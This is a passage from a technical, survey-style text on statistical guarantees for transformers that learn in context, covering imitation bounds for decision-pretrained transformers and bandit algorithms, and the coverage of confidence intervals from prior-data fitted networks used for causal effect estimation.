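The average of $W_t^2$ never decreases from round to round, so it is at most its value after all $T$ rounds. That value is the distribution ratio $\mathcal R$, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of histories. Summing over the rounds and applying Cauchy–Schwarz again bounds the total distance $\sum_t \mathbb E_\star[D_t]$ by a constant times $T\sqrt{\mathcal R}$ times the square root of the bracket above.

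The last step turns distance into reward. Imagine a run in which $q_\star$ chooses every action. Now let the model choose in the last round, then in the last two, and so on until it chooses in all $T$. Each change affects the choice in only one round, and $q_\star$ has produced the history up to that round, so the bound on $D_t$ applies. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total reward lies between $-T$ and $T$, so each change costs at most $2T$ times the total variation distance in that round. Adding up the changes gives

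$$\big|\text{reward}(\hat q) - \text{reward}(q_\star)\big| \le c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{M}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right).$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of rounds in which the model can deviate, and the other from the reward that a deviation can lose, as in the ledge example. In a bandit, a single odd action followed by good play loses little reward. We could use this by handing rounds to the model in the opposite order, from first to last, so that $q_\star$ always plays the remaining rounds. But then we would need the imitation error on histories that the model produces, which pretraining doesn't directly control.

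### Copying a learning algorithm

The choice of expert determines what the model learns. In algorithm distillation (Laskin et al., 2022), the context algorithm is also the expert, so the labels are the actions in the history. Then $q_\star = q_0$, $\mathcal R = 1$, and the bound is at its smallest.

Because the history contains the teacher's early mistakes as well as its later, better choices, the model copies the process of learning, and its choices improve over the rounds as the teacher's do. But the bound limits how far the model's reward can rise above the teacher's as well as how far it can fall below. If the teacher learns slowly, so does the model, and more pretraining data only makes the model match the teacher more closely.

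### Optimal labels produce Thompson sampling

A decision-pretrained transformer can do better than the algorithm that collected its data. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, label each history with the optimal action for its task, which is available in pretraining because the designers choose the tasks. If $a^*(P)$ is the best action for task $P$, the target algorithm is

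$$q_\star(a \mid h_t) = \sum_{P} \Pr(P \mid h_t)\,\mathbf 1\{a^*(P) = a\} = \Pr\big(a \text{ is optimal} \mid h_t\big).$$

Thompson sampling draws a task from the posterior and takes the best action for that task, so it chooses each action with the posterior probability that the action is optimal. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) likewise describes the trained model as implicitly forming a posterior, sampling a task and following that task's optimal policy.

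In the example with two actions, the unknown one is better with probability 1/4 after one failure and 1/16 after three. A model trained on optimal labels therefore still tries it 25% of the time after one failure and about 6% after three, while the greedy learner stops trying it. The training objective does not reward exploration. The model explores because the optimal label is uncertain, and only if we sample from its output instead of taking the most likely action.

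This derivation requires the context actions to depend only on the history, a condition that Lee and colleagues call compliance. The posterior is proportional to

$$\pi(P)\prod_{s<t} P(r_s \mid a_s)\, q_0(a_s\mid h_s),$$

where $r_s$ is the reward in round $s$. If $q_0$ has no access to the task, its factors are the same for every $P$ and cancel. Any compliant context algorithm with the same coverage then leads to the same target, however badly it plays.

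If the context actions come from someone who knows the task, however, the actions are evidence about which one is better. Suppose two actions are equally likely to be the better one, and the pretraining histories come from an expert who picks the better one 80% of the time. After the expert chooses action 1 once, the correct posterior in pretraining gives that action an 80% probability of being better, even before the reward is taken into account. At test time the model makes that choice itself, perhaps at random, and then treats it as if the expert had made it. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on such expert-biased histories worked well on fixed datasets that contained expert choices, where it behaved like a deliberately cautious algorithm.

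For problems with states, pretraining needs one more change. Posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling, draws one task and follows its optimal policy for a whole episode. A model that drew a new task at every step might head for one goal and then turn towards another. In the theorem's version of pretraining, the model therefore also receives optimal actions for earlier states in the episode. At test time it receives its own earlier actions instead, which keeps it consistent with the task it has implicitly drawn. The experiments leave out this extra input, so their model only approximates posterior sampling unless the problem is a bandit.

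Lee and colleagues prove that if the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, its behaviour has the same distribution as posterior sampling, so the known regret bounds for posterior sampling apply to it. When the test tasks come from $\pi$ and have $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $K$ episodes, the average regret is of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, up to logarithms. For linear bandits, in which the average reward is a linear function of $d$ features of the action, it is of order $d\sqrt T$, even if the histories come from a form of Thompson sampling that ignores the features and has a bound of order $\sqrt{AT}$. With 10,000 actions and five features, the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ falls from 100 to 5.

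Their experiments support this result. They trained a model on linear bandits with ten actions and two features, using histories from a version of Thompson sampling that did not receive the features. The model clearly beat that version and nearly matched an algorithm that did receive them. In Dark Room, an agent searches a 10 × 10 grid for a hidden goal over 100 steps and earns a point for each step it spends there. The model earned 61.5 points on goals outside its training set when given histories of random movement that averaged 1.1 points. It also learned faster online than algorithm distillation.

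The regret bound is far too weak to predict this. With $H = S = 100$ and $A = 5$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 5 million episodes, while the online tests lasted 40 episodes. The bound covers any environment of this size, but the pretraining tasks differ only in where the goal is.

### Labels that are only estimates

When nobody knows the optimal action, the expert can estimate it from the complete history, including rounds that the model hasn't reached. Lin and colleagues show that using this estimate adds $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}$ inside the bracket of Theorem 6. Here $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimated label's distribution to the posterior distribution of the optimal action, given the complete history.

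Under this condition, the ideal expert samples its label from the posterior over optimal actions. If the complete history leaves one action optimal with probability 0.9, the ideal expert names it 90% of the time. An expert who always names it has a divergence of $\log(1/0.9) = 0.105$. Even with $\mathcal R = 1$, keeping the extra term $T^2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}$ below $\sqrt T$ requires a divergence below $T^{-3}$, which is $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ for 200 rounds. To meet this, the expert must be almost certain of the optimal action or reproduce the posterior almost exactly.

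Models seem to perform well even when trained on suboptimal labels. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues replaced the optimal labels with actions from agents trained separately on each task by ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model performed about as well as the original and beat algorithm distillation on the same data.

### Network sizes and regret bounds

The theorem applies to any class of models that can represent $q_\star$ closely. Lin and colleagues construct transformers for three standard algorithms.

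LinUCB, an algorithm for linear bandits, estimates the reward weights by ridge regression, adds a bonus to actions whose rewards are still uncertain, and picks the action with the highest total. The transformer imitates a soft version, which chooses actions with probabilities that increase steeply with this total. LinUCB soon concentrates on a few actions, so the condition number of the ridge regression can grow in proportion to $T$. The number of layers needed for ordinary gradient descent then grows roughly in proportion to $T$. The construction uses accelerated gradient descent, which carries momentum from one step to the next, and its layer count grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$. For $T = 200$ and an error of 0.01, with the penalty and the bounds on actions, weights and noise all equal to 1, the formulas give 978 layers for accelerated gradient descent and 16,955 for ordinary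 gradient descent.

Thompson sampling for linear bandits also needs the spread of the posterior, so the network computes matrix square roots. UCB-VI, which is for problems with states, estimates rewards and transitions from past episodes, adds bonuses for rarely tried actions, and plans backwards from the end of the episode. The transformer represents a soft version of UCB-VI exactly, with a depth that doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

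The table leaves out constants and logarithms, except in the depth for UCB-VI. It also treats the parameters of two technical assumptions behind the Thompson sampling result as constants.

| Target | Layers | Heads per layer | Row width | $\log\mathcal N$ | Target's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | $\sqrt T$ | $A$ | $dA$ | $T^{3.5}d^2A^3$ | $d\sqrt T$ |
| Thompson sampling | $\sqrt T$ | $AT^{1/4}$ | $dAT^{1/4}$ | $T^{1.75}d^2A^3$ | $d\sqrt T$ |
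| UCB-VI | $2H+8$ | $HS^2A$ | $HS^2A$ | $H^4S^4A^3(K^2+HS^2A)$ | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}+H^3S^2A$ |

The trained model's regret is at most the target's regret plus the imitation term, which is of order

$$T^2\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal R\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{M}} .$$

For LinUCB and UCB-VI, which the model learns by algorithm distillation, $\mathcal R = 1$. For Thompson sampling, which it learns from optimal labels, $\mathcal R$ depends on the context algorithm.

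These networks are large. For Dark Room, the UCB-VI construction has 208 layers and rows of about 5 million entries. For LinUCB, the network must match the log-probabilities to within $T^{-3}$ to keep $T^2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}$ no larger than $\sqrt T$. With $T = 200$, $A = 10$ and $d = 5$, this accuracy requires feed-forward layers of about 3 million units.

### How many histories does LinUCB need?

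For the LinUCB bound to be useful, the imitation term should be no larger than $d\sqrt T$. With the covering number from the table, this requires

$$M \ge \frac{T^3\log\mathcal N}{d^2} = T^{6.5}A^3 .$$

For 200 rounds and ten actions, that is about $9\times10^{17}$ histories, ignoring constants and logarithms. The published covering bound rounds up some of the exponents. Multiplying out the network sizes directly gives about $10^{16}$ instead.

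Lin and colleagues used 100,000 histories in their experiment with these values of $T$ and $A$ and five features. With that many histories, the imitation term in the published bound is about 200 million. Total rewards lie between −200 and 200, so two of them can differ by at most 400.

The trained model, a small GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers, four heads per layer and rows of width 32, nevertheless came close to LinUCB. Over 500 simulated runs, its regret was slightly higher than LinUCB's and lower than that of Thompson sampling or a greedy rule. Thompson sampling was at a disadvantage, because it assumed a Gaussian prior while the true weights were uniform. Lin and colleagues suggest that the gap to LinUCB comes from the network's limited capacity. On a simpler problem with five actions and yes-or-no rewards, a transformer trained on histories from UCB, LinUCB's counterpart for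 bandits without features, matched UCB's regret almost exactly.

They also trained a model on this simpler problem with optimal labels, using 50,000 histories of random actions and 50,000 from Thompson sampling. Its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, as the theory predicts. UCB had lower regret than both, so the model reproduced Thompson sampling's weaker performance too. These results confirm which algorithm the model imitates, but the theorem does not explain why so few histories were enough.

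### When the context actions come from another algorithm

The distribution ratio can make the bound much worse. Suppose the history determines the target's action, while the context algorithm picks uniformly at random from $A$ actions. Each round contributes a factor of $1/(1/A) = A$, so $\mathcal R = A^T$ over $T$ rounds. With five actions and 200 rounds, this is about $6\times10^{139}$, and the required number of histories grows in proportion to $\mathcal R$. If the target sometimes takes an action that the context algorithm never takes, $\mathcal R$ is infinite.

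Thompson sampling is random at first, so its early rounds contribute less to $\mathcal R$, but once it settles on one action, the factor per round approaches $A$. An exponentially large $\mathcal R$ also increases the network size in the Thompson sampling theorem. The theorem sets the approximation error to $1/(\mathcal R T^3)$, and its stated network sizes omit powers of $\log(\mathcal R T^3)$, which grow as powers of $T$ when $\mathcal R = A^T$.

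Lin and colleagues recommend adding histories from the expert or a similar algorithm. If a fraction $\alpha$ of complete histories comes from the target algorithm, no history is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely under the target as under the mixture, so $\mathcal R \le 1/\alpha$. Their experiment used 50,000 histories of each kind, so $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\mathcal R \le 2$. Mixing within histories works much less well. If the learner flips a coin in each of 200 rounds to choose between the target's action and a random one, a deterministic target with five actions gives $\mathcal R = (1/0.6)^{200}$, or about $10^{44}$.

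Adding the target's histories also helps less than it appears to. With $\mathcal R = 1/\alpha$, the bound is the same as if we had kept only the $\alpha M$ histories from the target. And anyone who can run Thompson sampling to collect those histories already has the algorithm that pretraining was supposed to produce.

The experiments suggest that the problem is less severe than $\mathcal R$ implies. Lin and colleagues varied the share of Thompson sampling in the context data from 0 to 100%, and a smaller share led to higher regret. But even with purely random context actions, the model followed Thompson sampling for about 30 rounds. By then the ratio could be as large as $5^{30}$, or about $10^{21}$, although the model had trained on only 100,000 histories.

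One plausible explanation is that $\mathcal R$ compares exact sequences of actions, while a good bandit algorithm needs only the number of tries and the average reward for each action. Thirty choices among five actions have $5^{30}$ possible sequences but only 46,376 possible sets of counts. Random data cover the more balanced counts well. But after 30 rounds Thompson sampling often favours one action heavily, and such histories are rare in the random data.

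The data of Lee and colleagues avoid this difficulty without using Thompson sampling. For each pretraining history, they drew new action frequencies at random, so some histories consist almost entirely of one action. In a simplified case where every combination of action frequencies is equally likely, a target that always plays the same one of five actions has an $\mathcal R$ over 200 rounds of about 70 million instead of $6\times10^{139}$. This is still too large for the theorem to be useful, but the reduction may help explain why their model matched both UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 rounds after training on non-adaptive data.

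### Removing a factor of $T$

For algorithm distillation, one factor of $T$ is unnecessary. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies imitation learning in general, where a policy maps states to actions. A learning algorithm is such a policy if we treat the complete history as the state, so the paper's results apply.

They treat each history as one observation instead of $T$. In algorithm distillation the labels are the actions that produced the history, so the product of their predicted probabilities is the likelihood of the whole sequence of actions. Maximum likelihood then estimates the distribution of complete histories. For a finite class of $\mathcal N$ policies that includes the expert, the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of histories is at most $2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/M$, with no factor of $T$. The total reward is a function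 of the history, so the reward gap is of order

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{M}} .$$

If the expert is deterministic, the gap is only of order $T\log\mathcal N/M$. If the expert is random but can recover from any single odd action with little loss, the gap is of order $\sqrt{T\log\mathcal N/M} + T\log\mathcal N/M$. With $T = 200$, $\log\mathcal N = 500$ and $M = 100{,}000$ histories, and ignoring constants, the bounds compare as follows.

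| Bound | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| Theorem 6 with $\mathcal R = 1$ | 2,800 |
| Complete histories, any expert | 14 |
| Complete histories, expert who can recover | 2 |
| Complete histories, deterministic expert | 1 |

This is consistent with the ledge example, where the loss grew nearly as the square of the number of steps because the error per step stayed fixed. Maximum likelihood instead limits the chance of making any mistake during the whole walk, so if the same weights serve every step and $\log\mathcal N$ does not grow with $T$, the error per step shrinks as the walk gets longer. Foster and colleagues tested this by imitating trained agents in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and found that the share of reward lost did not increase with the length of the task. They also prove that the rates for deterministic and random experts are the best possible in general, even if the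 learner can question the expert during training.

For LinUCB, the required number of histories falls from $T^{6.5}A^3$ to $T^{4.5}A^3$, or about $2\times10^{13}$. This is 40,000 times fewer but still far more than the experiment used. Most of the remaining requirement comes from $\log\mathcal N$, which grows with $T$ because the construction becomes deeper and wider.

The improvement doesn't carry over directly to decision-pretrained transformers. Their labels are not the actions that produced the history, so predicting the labels well is not the same as estimating the distribution of histories. The proof therefore still needs the change of distribution, with its factor of $\sqrt{\mathcal R}$.

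### Games against an opponent

In a game, a policy may have to do well against an opponent who exploits its weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. A model that plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each is within 0.067 of this in total variation. It still breaks even on average against an equilibrium opponent, so the error does not show up in its average score there, but it loses an average of 0.1 points per game to an opponent who always plays paper.

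Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers as Game Players*, extend the theory to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They measure the Nash gap, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to the best response. In their decentralised version, each player has a separate transformer that never receives the opponent's actions. Both imitate V-learning, an algorithm for this setting. After $K$ episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states, and with at most $A$ actions per player, the average Nash gap is at most of order

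$$\sqrt{\frac{H^5SA\log(SAT)}{K}} + THS\sqrt{\frac{\log(TS\mathcal N/\delta)}{M}},$$

where $T = KH$. The first term is V-learning's own error, and the second is the imitation error. It has a factor of $TH$ instead of $T^2$ because the Nash gap concerns a single episode, in which a player can win or lose at most $H$ points.

The extra factor of $S$ arises because a best response may lead the game to states that the pretraining games rarely reached. Shi and colleagues therefore sample the teacher's action at every state in every round, not only at the state that occurred. This requires access to the teacher's action probabilities but no further play.

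V-learning is also harder to represent than UCB-VI. Each of its value estimates depends on the previous one, so the network's depth grows with the number of rounds. For 1,000 episodes of ten steps, this means on the order of 10,000 layers, compared with 28 for UCB-VI. Shi and colleagues give a similar result for a single transformer that controls both players. In small experiments, transformers trained on 20 games came close to their teachers' Nash gaps, and those trained on ten games did worse.

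### Other training signals

Some recent work replaces the labels instead of tightening the bound. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) reduces the need for expert or optimal labels by training a transformer on Q-learning targets. These targets estimate an action's total future reward from observed rewards and the model's own estimates for later steps. The paper derives bounds for linear bandits and problems with states, and separates the error due to the sample from the error due to the model.

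Another approach is to train on reward directly. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a result in which a model minimises regret during pretraining and, with enough pretraining histories, achieves vanishing average regret at test time. If the model generates its training histories by choosing its own actions, there is no separate context algorithm and no $\mathcal R$. It can also outperform any available teacher. But the guarantee can no longer depend on the model being close to a known algorithm, and *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the training dynamics are entirely different from those of supervised pretraining.

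## Does an average guarantee say anything about the one task at hand?

Suppose a trained model's average squared distance from its target, over tasks from $\pi$, is $\varepsilon$. A task with probability $p$ contributes $p$ times its error to this average, where its error is the average squared distance on that task, so its error can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $p = 0.0001$, this bound is 10. If all predictions lie between −1 and 1, the error can't exceed 4 anyway, so the average doesn't limit the error on this task any further.

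Markov's inequality is more reassuring about tasks as a group. At most a fraction $\varepsilon/t$ of them can have an error above $t$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ at most 1% have an error above 0.1, though we can't tell from it which ones. Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Fluctuate*, states both bounds for transformers that estimate treatment effects. When $\pi$ is continuous, every task has probability zero and the bound $\varepsilon/p$ is infinite, so a guarantee for one task has to rely on its similarity to other tasks.

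### Networks for people with one dataset

A good average may satisfy someone who makes predictions for thousands of tasks, but it usually won't satisfy a researcher with data from one hospital. This matters for prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers that learn from simulated datasets and then take a user's whole dataset as their prompt. Müller and colleagues introduced them in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022). The networks are trained to minimise log loss, so their target is the posterior predictive under the simulator's prior.

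The best-known example is TabPFN, which predicts from tables of data. Hollmann and colleagues presented it in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (*Nature*, 2025). Nagler's *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) linked the variance of such a network's predictions to its sensitivity to individual examples, and the bias to how strongly it concentrates on examples near the query.

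CausalPFN and related networks estimate the average treatment effect, the mean change in the outcome if everyone in a population switched from control to treatment. Here the population is the task, and the $n$ rows of the dataset are the examples. Users also want a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true effect in 95% of repeated samples from their own population.

### Even the exact posterior can miss

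Imitation error is only one reason a single task can go wrong. In the earlier example, with a standard normal prior on $\theta$ and nine noisy readings, the posterior standard deviation is 0.316, so the 95% interval extends 0.62 either side of the posterior mean. Averaged over $\pi$, the interval contains $\theta$ exactly 95% of the time. It contains $\theta$ 96% of the time when $\theta = 0$, but only 66% of the time when $\theta = 5$, because the prior then pulls the estimate towards zero by 0.5 on average.

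More readings fix this problem, because the pull shrinks like $1/n$ and the standard error only like $1/\sqrt n$. With 900 readings, the pull at $\theta = 5$ is 0.006, the standard error is 0.033, and coverage is back to 94.7%. Bernstein–von Mises theorems give conditions under which Bayesian and classical intervals also agree in harder problems when $n$ is large.

More readings don't remove imitation error. In the regression results, an imitation error as large as the target's own error was harmless because it changed the total error only by a constant factor. For valid intervals, however, the imitation error has to be much smaller than the target's own error. A bias of half a standard error lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to 92%, and a bias of one standard error lowers it to 83%.

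### Learning an estimate and its variance

Yan and colleagues train a transformer to output both an estimate $\beta$ and a variance $V$. The input is a dataset plus a query that names the quantity of interest, such as the treatment effect at a certain quantile. The simulator knows the true value $\beta_0$, which is the only label. For a single number, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\log V + \frac{n}{2V}(\beta_0-\beta)^2 .$$

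Let $m$ be the posterior mean of $\beta_0$ given the dataset. The average loss over the posterior is

$$\tfrac12\log V + \frac{n}{2V}\big\{\mathrm{Var}(\beta_0\mid D_n) + (m-\beta)^2\big\},$$

which is lowest at $\beta = m$ and $V = n\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta_0\mid D_n)$. The target algorithm therefore reports the posterior mean and $n$ times the posterior variance. The 95% interval is $\hat\beta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat V/n}$.

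Yan and colleagues compare this target with an efficient estimator, one with the lowest variance that statistical theory allows in large samples. Such an estimator behaves like the truth plus an average over the data,

$$\hat\beta = \beta_0 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \psi(Z_i) + \text{a remainder much smaller than } \frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

where $Z_i$ is a row of the dataset and $\psi$, the efficient influence function, describes how much each row moves the estimate. Its variance $V^\star$ is the lowest possible value of $V$. The usual way to build an efficient estimator is to derive $\psi$ by hand for each quantity and estimate it anew on each dataset. The transformer needs neither step.

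### What the prior must look like

Theorem 1 of Yan and colleagues shows that the posterior mean is efficient if the prior is suitable. They write the logarithm of a task's density, relative to a fixed reference distribution, as

$$\theta_1 b_1(z) + \dots + \theta_K b_K(z) + \text{remainder} + \text{constant},$$

where the $b_k$ are waves of increasing frequency. The number of terms $K$ is the complexity of the prior. In the reference case, the coefficients are independent Gaussians with standard deviations $\sigma k^{-a}$ for some $a > 1$, cut off so that their absolute values add up to at most a constant. Other priors qualify under these conditions:

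- The remainder is smaller than $1/\sqrt n$ for every pretraining task, so leaving it out costs less than the sampling error.
- The prior's density relative to the reference case stays within constant bounds and hardly changes over distances of $1/\sqrt n$, the scale on which the posterior varies.
- $K$ grows with $n$, but $K^3$ and $K^{2a}$ grow more slowly than $n$.

The quantity of interest must also vary smoothly with the task, and $V^\star$ must stay away from zero and infinity.

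$K$ has to grow because, with a fixed $K$, the posterior mean is efficient only for tasks that $K$ coefficients describe exactly. If $K$ grows too fast, the posterior is no longer close to normal, and the prior on the last coefficients becomes narrower than the sampling error and pulls them towards zero. This is the same pull as in the example with nine readings.

Together these conditions require the log density of the data to be very smooth, with roughly more than $1.5\,d$ derivatives, where $d$ is the number of continuous variables. With ten such variables, that means more than 15 derivatives. Yan and colleagues point out that methods built for a single quantity can require less smoothness, because a smooth influence function can make up for a rough density. Their theory also needs a prior that changes with $n$, while a network like TabPFN has one prior for datasets of every size.

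### Random tasks need about $K^2$ datasets

Theorem 2 bounds the imitation error. The hand-built transformer uses one attention head to average the $K$ functions $b_k$ over the dataset. These averages contain all the information about the coefficients in the reference case. Later layers then take gradient steps towards the most probable coefficients. The network has about $K^2$ weights, up to logarithms. For a prior of the reference type, the difference between the trained model's estimate and the posterior mean is at most of order $\sqrt{r_n/n}$, where

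$$r_n = \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{K^2\log^{2d+7}(nM)}{M} + K\sqrt{(\log n)/n} + K^3/n .$$

If $r_n$ goes to zero, the imitation error becomes negligible relative to the standard error. By Theorem 3, the trained model is then efficient and its intervals have the right coverage for tasks drawn at random from $\pi$ or from a distribution not too far from it in chi-squared divergence.

Under Theorem 3, coverage approaches 95% separately in all but a vanishing share of tasks. This is stronger than 95% coverage on average, which intervals could also achieve by always containing the truth in 95% of tasks and never in the other 5%. As with Markov's inequality, we don't know which tasks are the exceptions.

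The phrase "about $K^2$ datasets" omits a logarithmic factor that can be far larger than $K^2$. With $K = 5$, $n = 1000$ and three continuous variables, say an outcome and two covariates, $K^2$ is 25, but the logarithmic factor is at least $6.9^{13}$, or about 80 billion, so $M$ would have to be well above two trillion. Pretraining on more data also doesn't reduce the last two terms of $r_n$, which add up to 0.54 with all constants set to 1. They would allow a bias of 0.74 standard errors when $V^\star = 1$, enough to lower coverage to about 89%. With a million examples instead of 1000, the same terms allow only 0.14 standard errors.

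### One fixed task may need exponentially many

For a single task $P_\star$ that is smooth enough and lies inside the range of the prior, Theorem 4 gives the same conclusions as Theorem 3, but under far stricter requirements on pretraining. The proof shows how $\varepsilon/p$ enters when $P_\star$ itself has probability zero.

Call a task a neighbour of $P_\star$ if the chi-squared divergence of $P_\star$ from it is at most $1/n$. For datasets of $n$ independent rows, one plus the divergence is then at most $(1+1/n)^n < e$, so an event that is rare enough on datasets from a neighbour is also rare on datasets from $P_\star$. If the neighbours have total prior probability $p$, and the imitation error is too large on a fraction $\gamma$ of pretraining datasets, then it is too large on at most a fraction $\sqrt{e\gamma/p}$ of datasets from $P_\star$.

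The neighbours lie within about $1/\sqrt n$ in each of $K$ directions, so $p$ is roughly $n^{-K/2}$, or about $3\times10^{-8}$ for $K = 5$ and $n = 1000$. To keep failures on $P_\star$ below 1%, the model may fail on only about one in three billion pretraining datasets.

| | Random task | One fixed task |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining datasets $M$ | well above $K^2\log^{2d+7} n$ | $\exp(CK^2\log n)$ |
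| Weights | order $K^2\log^{2d+2} n$ | $\exp\{O(K^2\log n)\}$ |
| Optimisation error | tends to 0 | order $n^{-K/2}$ |

With $C = 1$, the condition on $M$ in the last column is $n^{K^2} = 10^{75}$ datasets. Much of this requirement comes from the network the proof constructs. The small network from Theorem 2 isn't accurate enough, so the proof replaces it with something close to a lookup table, which stores the posterior mean at every point of a very fine grid in $K$ dimensions. The number of entries is exponential in $K^2\log n$, and $M$ has to exceed the number of weights. A smaller network with the same accuracy would presumably need less data.

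It could not avoid exponential growth altogether, at least for this kind of guarantee, because Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound of $\exp(cK\log n)$ for a small constant $c$. With $c = 1$, this lower bound would be $10^{15}$ in the example, so the two bounds are very far apart.

The proof of the lower bound starts with a model that works well on $P_\star$. With fewer pretraining datasets than the bound requires, probably none of them resembles a sample from $P_\star$. We can then alter the model so that it shifts its estimate by $1/\sqrt n$ on datasets that do resemble such a sample and leaves its other answers almost unchanged. The two models have almost the same training loss, but the altered one is off by one standard error when $V^\star = 1$. Therefore, no guarantee at $P_\star$ can cover every model with a nearly minimal training loss.

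But this argument gives no reason to think that training would find the altered model. That model needs extra machinery that responds only to one small region of datasets, and a network that learns a simple rule from other tasks may well apply it correctly to $P_\star$ too. The lower bound limits what we can prove from the training loss alone, so a particular trained model may do much better.

### The experiments measure average coverage

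The transformer in Yan and colleagues' experiments has 20 layers and about 20 million weights. It trained for 500,000 steps, with 32 new simulated tasks per step on each processor. It estimated average treatment effects with lower error than CausalPFN and the classical methods at every sample size, and its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. It also did well on quantile effects, regression coefficients and survival times, and took about 0.02 seconds per dataset.

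Each coverage figure comes from 100 replications, with a new simulated task every time, so it measures coverage averaged over tasks. With one dataset per task, a network that failed completely on 5% of tasks could produce much the same figure as one that was right 95% of the time on every task. Telling these networks apart would require drawing many datasets from each of a range of tasks, including rare ones.

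The IHDP benchmark comes closer to a user's situation. It combines real covariates from 747 children in a trial of early support for premature infants with simulated outcomes, and neither the covariates nor the outcome functions came from the pretraining simulator. The mean absolute error was 0.055, against 0.069 for CausalPFN and 0.094 for a standard efficient estimator. This is good evidence that the estimates remain accurate on at least one unfamiliar kind of data, but the comparison doesn't include interval coverage.

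These results also don't test the theorems very directly. Yan and colleagues suggest that their network beats efficient estimators in small samples because the simulator's prior contains useful information about outcomes and treatment. The priors in the theorems are nearly flat, so they provide little such information. An informative prior helps on tasks that resemble the simulations but can introduce bias on others.

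### Confounding that the prior rarely contains

For example, suppose half the patients in a hospital are severely ill, which lowers their recovery score by 2, and treatment raises the score by 1. Doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Treated patients then score 0.2 lower on average than untreated ones, even though the treatment works. Severity is a confounder because it affects both treatment and outcome, so an estimate of the treatment's effect has to adjust for it.

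Suppose the prior makes the model underestimate the effect of severity by 10%, at −1.8 instead of −2. The adjusted treatment effect is then $-0.2 + 0.6\times1.8 = 0.88$ instead of 1. An error of 0.12 might not matter much for predicting recovery, but it is six standard errors in a study with a standard error of 0.02.

Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, argue that existing networks are prone to this. They simulated 512 datasets from each network's prior and measured confounding as the true effect minus the plain difference in outcomes between treated and untreated. The values clustered around zero, partly because a simulator that draws the treatment rule and the outcome function separately seldom makes both depend strongly on the same covariates. Yan and colleagues' simulator also draws its treatment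 rule separately, so it may share this weakness.

As $n$ grows, the bias may shrink more slowly than the standard error. If the error in the outcome function shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, a typical rate for a function that is not very smooth, the bias can grow like $n^{1/6}$ when measured in standard errors. Larger datasets would then make the intervals worse. This does not contradict Theorem 1, whose smoothness conditions are meant to exclude this case.

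### Correcting the estimate afterwards

The remedy that Melnychuk and colleagues propose uses the influence function. Let $A$ be 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, let $\hat e(X)$ be the estimated probability of treatment, and let $\hat\mu_A(X)$ be the predicted outcome. The correction adds the average of

$$\frac{A-\hat e(X)}{\hat e(X)\{1-\hat e(X)\}}\,\big\{Y-\hat\mu_A(X)\big\}$$

to the original estimate. In the hospital example, with the correct treatment probabilities, it adds exactly 0.12 and restores the true effect of 1. If we use 75% and 25% instead of 80% and 20%, it adds 0.085, for an estimate of 0.965. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the outcomes and the treatment probabilities. If both errors shrink like $n^{-1/3}$, their product shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$, which is fast enough.

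Melnychuk and colleagues get an interval by applying the correction to many random draws of the outcome and treatment functions. A prior-data fitted network only predicts each query separately, so they construct the draws by repeatedly sampling an imaginary new row and updating the predictions as if it were real. They use the network for the first prediction and a formula that takes less compute for the updates, partly because such networks often drift when they process their own samples.

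An experiment on 77 benchmark datasets compared the uncertainty of corrected and uncorrected versions of each model with that of an efficient estimator. For TabPFN, a corrected version came closest in 71% of runs. For CausalPFN at one of its two settings, the uncorrected version came closest in 54%. CausalPFN was trained on simulated causal data and may already adjust for confounding, and the confounding in these benchmarks resembled that in its prior.

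The correction works only if the network's estimates keep improving with more data. In simulations with TabPFN, the product of the two errors, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, fell at first but rose again above about 5,000 rows. TabPFN estimated treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1 poorly. Melnychuk and colleagues therefore consider current networks useful mainly for medium-sized datasets.

### Changing the labels instead

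Zhang applies the correction during pretraining. In a hypothetical hospital where smoking lowers birth weight by 150 g, a network trained mostly on effects near zero might report 75 g for sample after sample. To prevent this, Zhang labels each simulated dataset with the true effect plus the average of the influence function over that dataset. This label is the estimate an ideal efficient estimator would give, and it can be computed from quantities known in the simulation.

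In the example with nine readings, $\psi(Y) = Y - \theta$, so the new label is the average of the readings. A model that minimises squared error then learns to return that average instead of pulling it towards zero. Its interval covers each $\theta$ 95% of the time, including $\theta = 5$. But the interval is 5% wider, and the average error over $\pi$ is slightly higher.

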